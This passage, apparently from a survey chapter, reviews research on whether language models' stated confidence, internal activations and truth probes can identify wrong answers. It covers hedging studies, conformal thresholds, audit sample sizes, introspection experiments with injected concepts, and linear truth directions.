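Yona and colleagues propose a way around the trade-off. If a well-calibrated model is 60% sure of each answer in a group, about 60% of those answers are right, and discarding the group loses them. The model could instead give the answers and say how unsure it is, as a doctor distinguishes a diagnosis from a hypothesis. This keeps the information but leaves the reader to decide what to check, so it works only if the stated doubt matches how likely each answer is to be wrong and readers act on it.

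Without special prompting, models rarely express doubt in their wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" For about a third of the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. When they did answer, their error rate was 52%, compared with 39% on the complete questions. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

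Over both versions, 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge at all, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. A reader who accepted every unhedged answer would have lowered the error rate from about 44% to 40%. (What counts as a hedge is partly a matter of judgement. The two raters agreed only moderately at first and scored the answers again after rereading the definitions.)

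Hedges can make people less likely to accept an AI system's answers, including correct answers that are hedged by mistake. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people rated an AI system's contributions to a shared task. When the researchers used the correct answers to hedge all the incorrect contributions and no others, acceptance of the incorrect ones fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. The system's own uncertainty was a less accurate guide, since 13 of the 42 contributions it flagged were correct. When the flagged contributions were hedged, acceptance of the incorrect ones fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant, and acceptance of the correct ones fell from 87% to 49%.

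Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether hedging the least confident answers helps raters spot errors. Raters saw an answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. The scoring gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases the rater would have judged correctly or incorrectly without the explanation, so that a rater could not score well by approving everything. A score of 0.5 is chance.

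Researchers ranked answers by token probability, verbalized confidence or P(True), then rewrote the explanations for the least confident answers to sound unsure. If confidence had identified the errors, rewriting only some of the explanations should have worked best. In most settings, rewriting all or none of them worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02.

Adding information worked better than changing the tone. On factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. On math problems, pointing out where other attempts at the same problem disagreed raised it by 0.024 to 0.083, but this did not help consistently on factual questions. This fits the earlier results on agreement, where comparing repeated samples revealed calculation errors much better than false beliefs.

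All the raters in these tests were language models. In a separate study, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of 19 students on competition math and found moderate agreement, but the students saw none of the rewritten explanations. The tests therefore provide only indirect evidence about human readers, particularly for factual questions.

### The threshold itself needs checked answers

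A user who still wants to accept answers above some confidence threshold can't choose that threshold from the scores alone, as with the invented Model C. Someone has to draw a random sample of the accepted answers, check the sampled answers externally and count the errors.

If a share p of the accepted answers is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. So if 300 random checks find no errors, the user can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n checks with no errors is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 checks with no errors, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. A single error among 300 checks raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

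Such an audit would quickly show that the simulation's scores are unreliable. In the simulation, 12% of the accepted answers were wrong, so a sample of 300 of them would contain about 37 errors.

However, a clean audit only provides evidence about the average error rate in the population sampled. Suppose 1% of accepted answers concern drug doses, half of these are wrong, and all answers on other topics are correct. The overall error rate is then 0.5%, and more than one in five audits of 300 answers would find no errors. The user could audit the dose answers separately, but only after realizing that their error rate might be different. The audit's result also applies to next month's questions only if they resemble this month's.

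The 95% also holds only if the user chose the threshold before looking at the sample. If the user tries many thresholds on the same checked answers and keeps the most lenient one that passes, a bad threshold is more likely to pass by chance. One remedy is to start with the strictest threshold, relax it step by step and stop at the first failure.

Conformal methods turn this kind of sampling into a general procedure. On a multiple-choice test, for example, each option gets a score for how badly it fits the question, according to the model. A tester records the correct option's score on each of 99 questions with known answers and finds the 90th smallest. On a new question, the tester keeps every option that scores no higher than that. The correct option has at least a 90% chance of being kept, because its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99.

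The argument assumes that the checked questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they could swap places without making the data any more or less likely. In terms of the audit, the new question must be like another random draw from the same pile as the checked ones. The argument doesn't assume anything about how the model works or whether its scores are calibrated. If the scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the procedure keeps nearly every option and is of little use.

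For open-ended answers, nobody can list every acceptable wording, so some researchers use conformal methods to decide when a model should decline to answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that these methods can limit either the chance that the model answers and is wrong (5% in the simulation) or the chance that it is wrong given that it answers (12%). The paper argues for limiting the second, which is also what a person relying on an accepted answer needs.

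Salem and colleagues use a threshold method of this sort. They compute an upper limit on the error rate at each candidate threshold, then choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping that limit acceptable. Their formula gives the same result as the one above when there are no errors. They tested the method with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. When they changed the mix of question types after setting the threshold, the standard method exceeded its permitted error rate in up to 47% of trials.

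Their own version sets a separate threshold for each type and difficulty of question. With the two more accurate models, it never exceeded the limit in 500 trials on school science questions, but its acceptance rate was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than the standard method's. On the harder MMLU-Pro exam, it accepted no answers from one of those two models and still slightly exceeded the limit with the other. The guarantee can therefore be restored for known groups of questions if each group has enough checked answers, but on hard questions the method may accept no answers.

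Exchangeability can also fail when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines post-calibration changes to how a model runs, which alter its scores. Meyer and colleagues found that rewording a prompt moved the scores of up to 9% of fixed answers across a threshold of 0.8. An operator who updates the model or edits the prompt needs new checks before relying on the old threshold.

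### Using confidence to save checks

Confidence can reduce the number of checks even if nobody accepts a single answer because of it. Suppose a company wants to know what share of a model's 100,000 answers is right. It could check a random sample and report the share that passes. Prediction-powered inference also uses the confidence scores of the unchecked answers. The estimate has two parts:

estimated accuracy = average confidence over the unchecked answers + average of (correctness − confidence) over the checked answers

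Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If confidence averages 90% on the unchecked answers, and the checked answers average 90% confidence but 75% accuracy, the correction is 75 − 90 = −15 points and the estimate is 75%. Overconfidence doesn't harm the estimate, because the correction subtracts the overconfidence measured on the checked answers.

The saving depends on how well the scores account for differences between answers. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the variance of the estimate as σ_f²/N + σ_ε²/n, where N is the number of unchecked answers, n is the number of checked ones, σ_f² is the variance of the confidence scores, and σ_ε² is the variance of the difference between correctness and confidence. The first term is close to zero when N is very large, and the second is small if the scores follow correctness closely.

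As a rule of thumb, if the model's confidence explains a share R² of the variance in correctness, the best weighting of the scores reduces the number of checks needed to estimate accuracy by a fraction of about R², so an R² of 0.5 halves it. For the simulation by Yona and colleagues, R² works out to about 0.13. Estimating an accuracy of 75% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, normally takes about 800 checks. With these scores it would take about 700.

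The number of checks needed would fall close to zero only if the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and a user could not know that it did without checking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a stricter limit for the case in which one model judges another. If the judge grades answers correctly no more often than the evaluated model answers questions correctly, its verdicts can at best halve the number of checks, however many verdicts are available. The proof covers any unbiased estimate based on yes-or-no verdicts and random sampling. A version for graded scores, such as probabilities, covers prediction-powered inference.

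The savings measured on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, were mostly much smaller. High agreement with the correct answers does not guarantee a saving either. If the evaluated model is 90% accurate, a judge that approves every answer is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong.

The theorem also applies to a model's own confidence if it meets the same condition. The simulated scores meet it, and their saving is far below the limit. But the limit does not apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, Model C's scores explain all the variance in correctness, even though the model gets 40% of answers wrong. Only checked answers can establish whether a real model's confidence is ever that good on hard questions.

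This method estimates an average and does not identify which answers are wrong. It is useful for monitoring a model or comparing two versions, but of little use to someone who needs to rely on a particular answer.

### What labelled errors make possible

All of these methods use checks that can come back negative. A theorem in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) suggests why that matters. The theorem concerns whether a program given only examples of true statements could learn to tell if a model ever produces false ones.

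In this setup, the truth is a set K of statements. The detector has a list of candidate sets that includes K, but it is not told which one is K. It can check whether any given statement belongs to any given candidate, and whether the language model would produce a given statement. It receives the true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement appears eventually. After each one, it outputs a verdict on whether everything the model produces is in K. It succeeds if all its verdicts are correct from some point on.

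According to the theorem, this is possible exactly when the detector could identify K among the candidates from the same examples. Linguists and computer scientists have studied this identification problem since the 1960s, and it has no solution for most collections of candidates.

For example, suppose a language model makes statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first few are. The detector is shown only true statements. If their numbers keep rising, it must at some point answer that the model makes no false statements. Suppose the highest number at that point is 50, and from then on only the first 50 statements appear, over and over. Perhaps only those 50 are true, so the detector must eventually change its answer. Then number 51 appears, followed by higher ones, and it must change back, because no true example can rule out that every statement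 is true. Whoever chooses the examples can repeat this forever, so the detector never settles on an answer.

(The paper gives a different illustration, in which the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2 and so on, and states that detection is impossible there. That is a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the examples soon reveals which set is K. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

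Labelled errors remove the difficulty. Suppose every statement eventually appears in a list, labelled true or false. The detector checks whether the model would produce any statement labelled false, and guesses that the model makes no false statements until it finds one. This guess may be wrong for a long time, but if the model does make errors, one will eventually appear in the list. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every countable collection of candidates.

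The setting is far from practice. It has no prompts, no mislabelled examples and no limit on computing time, and the detector only has to succeed eventually. The verdict also concerns the model as a whole, but current language models are already known to make some false statements, and users want to know which ones are false. The impossibility result rules out guaranteed success for every order of examples, so it doesn't rule out a detector that is usually right.

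The theorem's detector also has no access to confidence scores. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that confidence is useless for finding errors, and Karbasi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that expert-labelled errors are "fundamentally necessary" for real detectors. Their result does fit Cacioli's finding that training produced useful confidence ratings only once it included questions the model got wrong. The theorem doesn't show how many labelled errors a detector needs.

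## Does a stated confidence come from the model inspecting its own states?

The detector in Karbasi and colleagues' theorem has only example statements and the language model's output. A model that rates its own answer might have more information, because the activations behind the answer belong to the same computation. When the model writes "90%", the number could come from an internal estimate that this particular answer is right, or it could come from the type of question. For example, language models usually do well on capital cities, so anyone who reads such a question can guess that the model will probably get it right.

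### When the model computes its rating

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has a list of several thousand numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to that list. In steering, researchers add this pattern to the activations while the model is running. If the model then writes something different, the direction affects the output and isn't just correlated with it.

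Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used steering to find out when a model computes its confidence. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, and then instructions for rating the answer, ending in a colon after which the model wrote its rating. The model might compute the rating at the colon, or compute it earlier and store it. Activations can't depend on later tokens, so whatever the model computes at the line break, it computes before any request for a rating.

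Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of Gemma 3 27B. Steering at the colon also changed the rating, but only in later layers. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. The researchers then copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same.

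They also blocked parts of the model from reading other parts. When the colon could not read directly from the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. When it could not read from the line break, about 21% changed. The model therefore seems to assess its answer automatically and look up the assessment later. This is probably not the only route, since most ratings stayed the same when the line break was blocked, and with a longer prompt blocking it had no effect.

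The stored assessment is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Despite this extra information, the ratings were worse at finding errors than a simple average of the answer's log-probabilities (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in any strong sense.

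### An accurate signal the model does not state

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examines why stated confidence is so often wrong. Miao and Ungar had models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, then trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from activations recorded before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked for it without solving the question, and explained up to 85% of the variance.

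The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between the directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same). Miao and Ungar conclude that poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

That conclusion is stronger than the geometry supports. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the result means that the probes' directions are about as similar as they would be by chance. Signals along perpendicular directions can still be correlated across questions, which is how stated confidence can remain somewhat informative.

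The practical test is more persuasive. For each question, Miao and Ungar used the first probe to estimate how often the model would be right, then steered the model until its stated confidence was close to that estimate. On competition math, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. (The paper describes this as a 4- to 7-fold improvement, but these figures give a range of 3.4 to 10.6.)

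The information was evidently available in the model's internal states. But the researchers extracted it with a probe trained on answers that had been checked, and steering only made the model state the result. A user with access to the probe could use the probe's estimate directly, without steering the model.

Miao and Ungar found that when they asked a model only for a confidence rating, the direction of high confidence in its activations partly matched the direction of high accuracy, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When they asked for a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but they asked for the rating first and recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so written reasoning could not have caused the effect. The result therefore doesn't contradict Tao and colleagues, who found that models state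 better confidence after writing out their working.

### Confidence and the decision not to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence is a by-product that affects nothing else the model does. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and rated their confidence. They then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to give no answer.

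The lower a model's confidence in the first round, the more likely it was to abstain in the second. This link was about ten times as strong as the links between abstention and other possible causes, such as the wording of the question or how easily a search could find relevant text. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, but it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

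Gemma abstained less when steered toward high confidence and more when steered toward low confidence. This is less surprising given that the researchers built the steering direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions where it preferred one only weakly. The direction may therefore represent a tendency to abstain as much as confidence. The combined evidence still makes it likely that confidence and abstention depend on some of the same internal information.

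None of this shows that the information is correct. To get calibrated scores from the token probabilities, the researchers needed another 1,000 questions with known answers.

### Injecting a concept

Everything a model writes depends on its internal states, so that dependence alone does not make a stated confidence introspective. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report of its state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. The connection between the state and the report must be internal, so a model that infers its state by rereading its own earlier output does not qualify. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before reporting it.

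The last condition rules out some true reports. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" because "love" is now the most likely word to follow "about". The sentence is true, but nothing in the model registered the state before it wrote the word.

Lindsey's main experiment creates a known internal state and asks the model about it:

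1. The researcher records a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for many other words. The difference is a direction that stands for bread.
2. The model reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations. The prompt then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. On some trials, the researcher adds the bread direction to the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials, the researcher adds nothing.
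4. Another model grades the reply. It counts as a success if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning bread and then identifies it correctly.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of Anthropic's released models reported an injection in 100 control trials. The low rate of false alarms matters because a model that always reported an injection would detect every real one.

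Lindsey tried to rule out two simpler explanations for the model's reports of injected thoughts. Injection might make the model say yes to any question, but it did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions. The model might also claim to detect a thought because that gives it an excuse to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. But when the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported injections on 18% of 50 trials.

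Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the problem of confidence. Lindsey forced a word such as "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread direction earlier in the conversation, the model more often answered that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the direction after the forced word did not have this effect. The model's answer seems to come from a record of what it had been about to say, and the answer was wrong because the injection had altered that record.

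### Something odd, or something inside?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that models might pass the injection test by noticing that something is unusual, rather than by detecting a change in their own activations. To test this, the paper adds trials that change the text without directly altering the activations. For example, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

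When the only choices were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but Llama also labelled the altered prompts as injected thoughts. When the choices were altered text, altered activations or neither, Llama's accuracy dropped to near chance, and it chose altered activations too often. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B, which had almost never reported an injection in the two-choice test, did not tell the two kinds of change apart either.

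Singh and colleagues also examined experiments modeled on biofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own heart rate or brain activity. Researchers turn a model's activations for each sentence into a label, show the model some labeled sentences, and ask it to label new ones. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model, though earlier researchers had taken success at this task as evidence that a model can monitor its activations.

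In one test, the labels recorded how strongly the activations favored a known fact over a contradictory claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B predicted 48% of these labels correctly. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted 57% correctly, and always choosing the most common label would have been correct 42% of the time. In another test, the labels came from a probe for moral wrongdoing. When the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels to remove any connection to morality, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label.

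These are good reasons to doubt the original claims, but they don't show that models lack access to their states. People can report that they are angry, but probably not whether an arbitrary group of their neurons is active, so a model might be able to introspect and still fail on shuffled labels. A prompt about an obsession with bread presumably changes the activations for bread too, and a model could detect that change without being able to distinguish whether the text or a researcher caused it.

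Singh and colleagues also argue that a model could report something about its activations that nobody could infer from the text and still not be introspecting. A model that labels a film review as positive also reads the label off its activations, and nobody calls that introspection. The researchers reserve the term for a second-order process, one that takes another of the model's computations as its subject and can fail separately from it. For example, a model might give a right answer with badly calibrated confidence. In their view, behavior alone cannot reveal such a process, so researchers have to find it inside the model.

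### Detecting without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. Neither reported one in the 80 control trials. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%.

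The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected the injection about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, especially with injections in later layers. The simplest explanation is that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. The injection keeps pushing its word choice toward the right concept, sometimes hard enough that the model names it.

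Some of the detection is also doubtful. At many layers, injection made Qwen just as likely to report that a different model had received an injected thought as to report that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen also said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of replies, and it answered yes 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported its own injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models do seem able to introspect.

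Results from smaller models raise more doubt. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injecting a concept into Llama-3.1-8B raises the probability of "yes" by the same amount whatever the question, and contrasts this with the large Claude models. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model that handles images and text reported 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3% of them. It named 8.7% when the prompt did not ask about injected thoughts.

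Detecting that something is off without identifying it would be a serious weakness for most self-reports, but it is less of a problem for confidence. A model that cannot tell bread from apples cannot explain its reasoning, but it could still give an answer a low rating if it had a general signal that something was off, just as a person can when an answer feels wrong for reasons they can't name. None of the injection experiments tests whether ordinary mistakes trigger that signal.

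### Who else could have known?

Much of the disagreement comes from two definitions of introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) uses a "lightweight" definition, which does not require direct or privileged access to mental states. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter one, under which introspection must yield information about the system's internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

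The definitions lead to different conclusions about a test that *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next token. But Song and colleagues found that the model's report followed the style of the sentence. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and when asked for a "factual" one, it reported a low temperature. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence identified the temperature just as well.

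The best-known evidence that models have privileged access to their own states is an experiment by Binder and colleagues (2025), which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and trained another on records of the first model's behavior. The first model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the second did, so it seems to have used information that the records did not contain. In a study of grammar, however, a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own token probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

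Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's models had some privileged access, but point out that the models acquired this skill through training. The models may also have predicted their behavior by running through the hypothetical case, without inspecting any state. Similarly, you can predict what you would order in a restaurant by imagining yourself reading the menu. This gives you an advantage over other people in predicting your choice, but it doesn't tell you how you make it.

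More recent work has not settled the question. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would behave, but that this ability does not carry over easily between tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

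Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their states as well as report them. A model had to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score that the researchers secretly computed from its activations. Four models showed only small and inconsistent effects.

For confidence, a fair test of privileged access would give a second model the same question and answer, along with a record of which questions the first model had got right, and compare the two models' ratings. The study of stored ratings did not run this test, but it found that the assessment at the line break draws on the text of the answer, which another model could also read. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that models gain least from checking their own work, which suggests that any advantage from privileged access is too small to make up for repeating the same mistakes when checking.

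### Mechanisms behind the reports

Several studies from 2026 look for the mechanisms that Singh and colleagues asked for. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that earlier work traced the detection of injected concepts to a circuit that answers no by default. Evidence of an injection suppresses the components that produce this answer. The circuit develops during preference optimization, the training stage that teaches a model which responses people prefer. Singh and colleagues add that one learned adjustment to the activations raised detection reports by about 75% without changing most of the underlying computation.

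Lederman and Mahowald similarly found that when a model denied an injection, its middle layers often favored "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as on control trials. Later layers then reversed this preference. Whether a model reports a state thus depends partly on a threshold set in training. The signal and the threshold can go wrong separately, as discrimination and calibration can.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". The text was identical with and without an injection, so it gave no clue to the answer. Averaged over six answer formats, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These rates are somewhat inflated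 because the test used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. When nothing was injected, the models still named a position 11% to 37% of the time.

The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, components that carry information between tokens. "Gate heads" in the middle layers mainly affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer mainly affected which position it named. In one test, they gave the gate heads the values from an injection at one position and the router heads the values from an injection at another. The models named the position that matched the router heads' values in 38% to 40% of trials and the one that matched the gate heads' values in 3% to 5%.

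This answers part of Singh and colleagues' objection, because a model can't locate an injection from text that never changes. Zou and colleagues also argue that detecting an anomaly is introspection under Lindsey's conditions, not an alternative to it, if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. Singh and colleagues would still want evidence of a second-order process, so the remaining disagreement is largely about what "introspection" means.

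Injected concepts are artificial, so the mechanism that detects them may be unrelated to a model's ordinary states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence of a connection, because the components that detect anomalies also help the model report signals that arise in its own processing. But the models in that study were trained for the task, and the paper takes no position on whether models without that training have privileged access.

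In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a way to recognize a grounded report without checking its content. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about five features of a product, such as the noise and price of a washing machine, but never to describe those preferences. Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the preferences, but its descriptions had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

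The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate self-reporter, and measured how closely the learned weights that mattered for choosing matched those that mattered for describing. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can distinguish the groups on average but can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose description is right but does not come from the process it describes.

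If the method worked for confidence, it could show that a rating comes from the same process as the answer, but not that the answer is right. To develop the method, the researchers also needed models whose preferences they already knew, because they had nothing else to test it against.

### Useful without introspection, wrong with it

A confidence rating can predict errors even if the model has no access to its own states. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about famous people and gets 45 right, then answers 50 about obscure people and gets 15 right. It gives a confidence of 90% for every answer about a famous person and 30% for every answer about an obscure one. These ratings are perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC is 0.81, which is within the usual range for factual questions. Yet they depend only on how famous the person is, and anyone who knew the model's record on each group could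 have given the same ratings.

For someone deciding which answers to check first, this doesn't matter, because the reviewer can use the ratings to start with the obscure people, where 35 of the 40 errors are. It matters more to someone who wants to accept single answers, because the ratings don't distinguish the five famous people the model got wrong from the ones it got right. It also matters if the next batch of questions is about obscure people whom the training data happened to cover well. The model will still state 30% for them, whereas a rating based on the particular answer might rise. Kumaran and colleagues' evidence that ratings draw on an assessment of the answer is encouraging, although their model's AUROC of 0.71 is lower than that of the invented model that looks only at fame.

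Even perfect introspection can give false assurance. If a model's activations represent a wrong answer as right, as they may have for the boxer in Meyer and colleagues' test, better access to them would make the model report the mistake more faithfully. In the boxer's case, a user would still need to check a boxing record to find the mistake.

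## Can a probe read from activations whether an answer is true?

A user with access to a probe like Miao and Ungar's could rely on its score instead of the model's stated confidence. But this works only if the activations encode something close to whether the answer is true.

### How researchers build a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed a typical procedure:

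1. The researchers collect statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia".
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the final full stop, where they can draw on the whole sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a list h of 4,096 numbers.
3. They search for a list of weights w and a constant b that make the score σ(w·h + b) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. To get w·h, they multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
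4. They test the probe on statements left out of the training.

The weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average activations, so they don't need b. A quicker way to find w is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses this method with fifty labelled examples.

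Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The second is positive whenever a sentence names a city and its country, even if it denies that the city is there. The table compares a probe trained on the first two statements with one trained on all four. Each probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

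| Statement | True? | h | Score, trained on the first two | Score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Australia | no | (−1, −2) | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | (1, −2) | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The first probe has w = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). It classifies both of its training statements correctly and both negated statements incorrectly, with near certainty each time, because it relies mostly on the association between city and country. For the second probe, the association cancels out of the averages, so w = (2, 0) and the probe classifies all four statements correctly.

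Poulis and colleagues found the same failure in a real model. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences without "not" separated true from false almost perfectly on new sentences of that kind. On negated sentences its AUROC was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, a probe trained the same way worked on both kinds of sentence.

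### Does the direction carry over to new subjects?

The best-known early evidence for a general truth direction comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which tested Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95% of statements translating Spanish words as true or false.

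The probes detected more than whether text was likely. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling whether statements like this were true.

The directions also affected the models' output. Marks and Tegmark had a model label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE" and added a truth direction to its activations when a statement was false. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from their best probe moved the probabilities of the two labels 85% of the way to their usual values for true statements.

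A later check in *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) supports the result on translations but not all of the others. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of the same statements, with no access to activations. It was 97% to 99% accurate within the two sets of number comparisons, so a probe's success there proves very little. When Garg trained it on the comparisons and tested it on the translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the original probes reached 97%, a difference that the wording can't explain.

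*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) suggests why such a direction might develop. In the training data for its small model, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so telling them apart helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorized individual facts, and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction. If large models learn the direction the same way, it partly reflects which claims appear together in their training text, and that could mislead a probe wherever many texts repeat the same mistake.

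Marks and Tegmark chose simple statements that the models were very likely to understand. They acknowledge that this kept them from distinguishing truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed.

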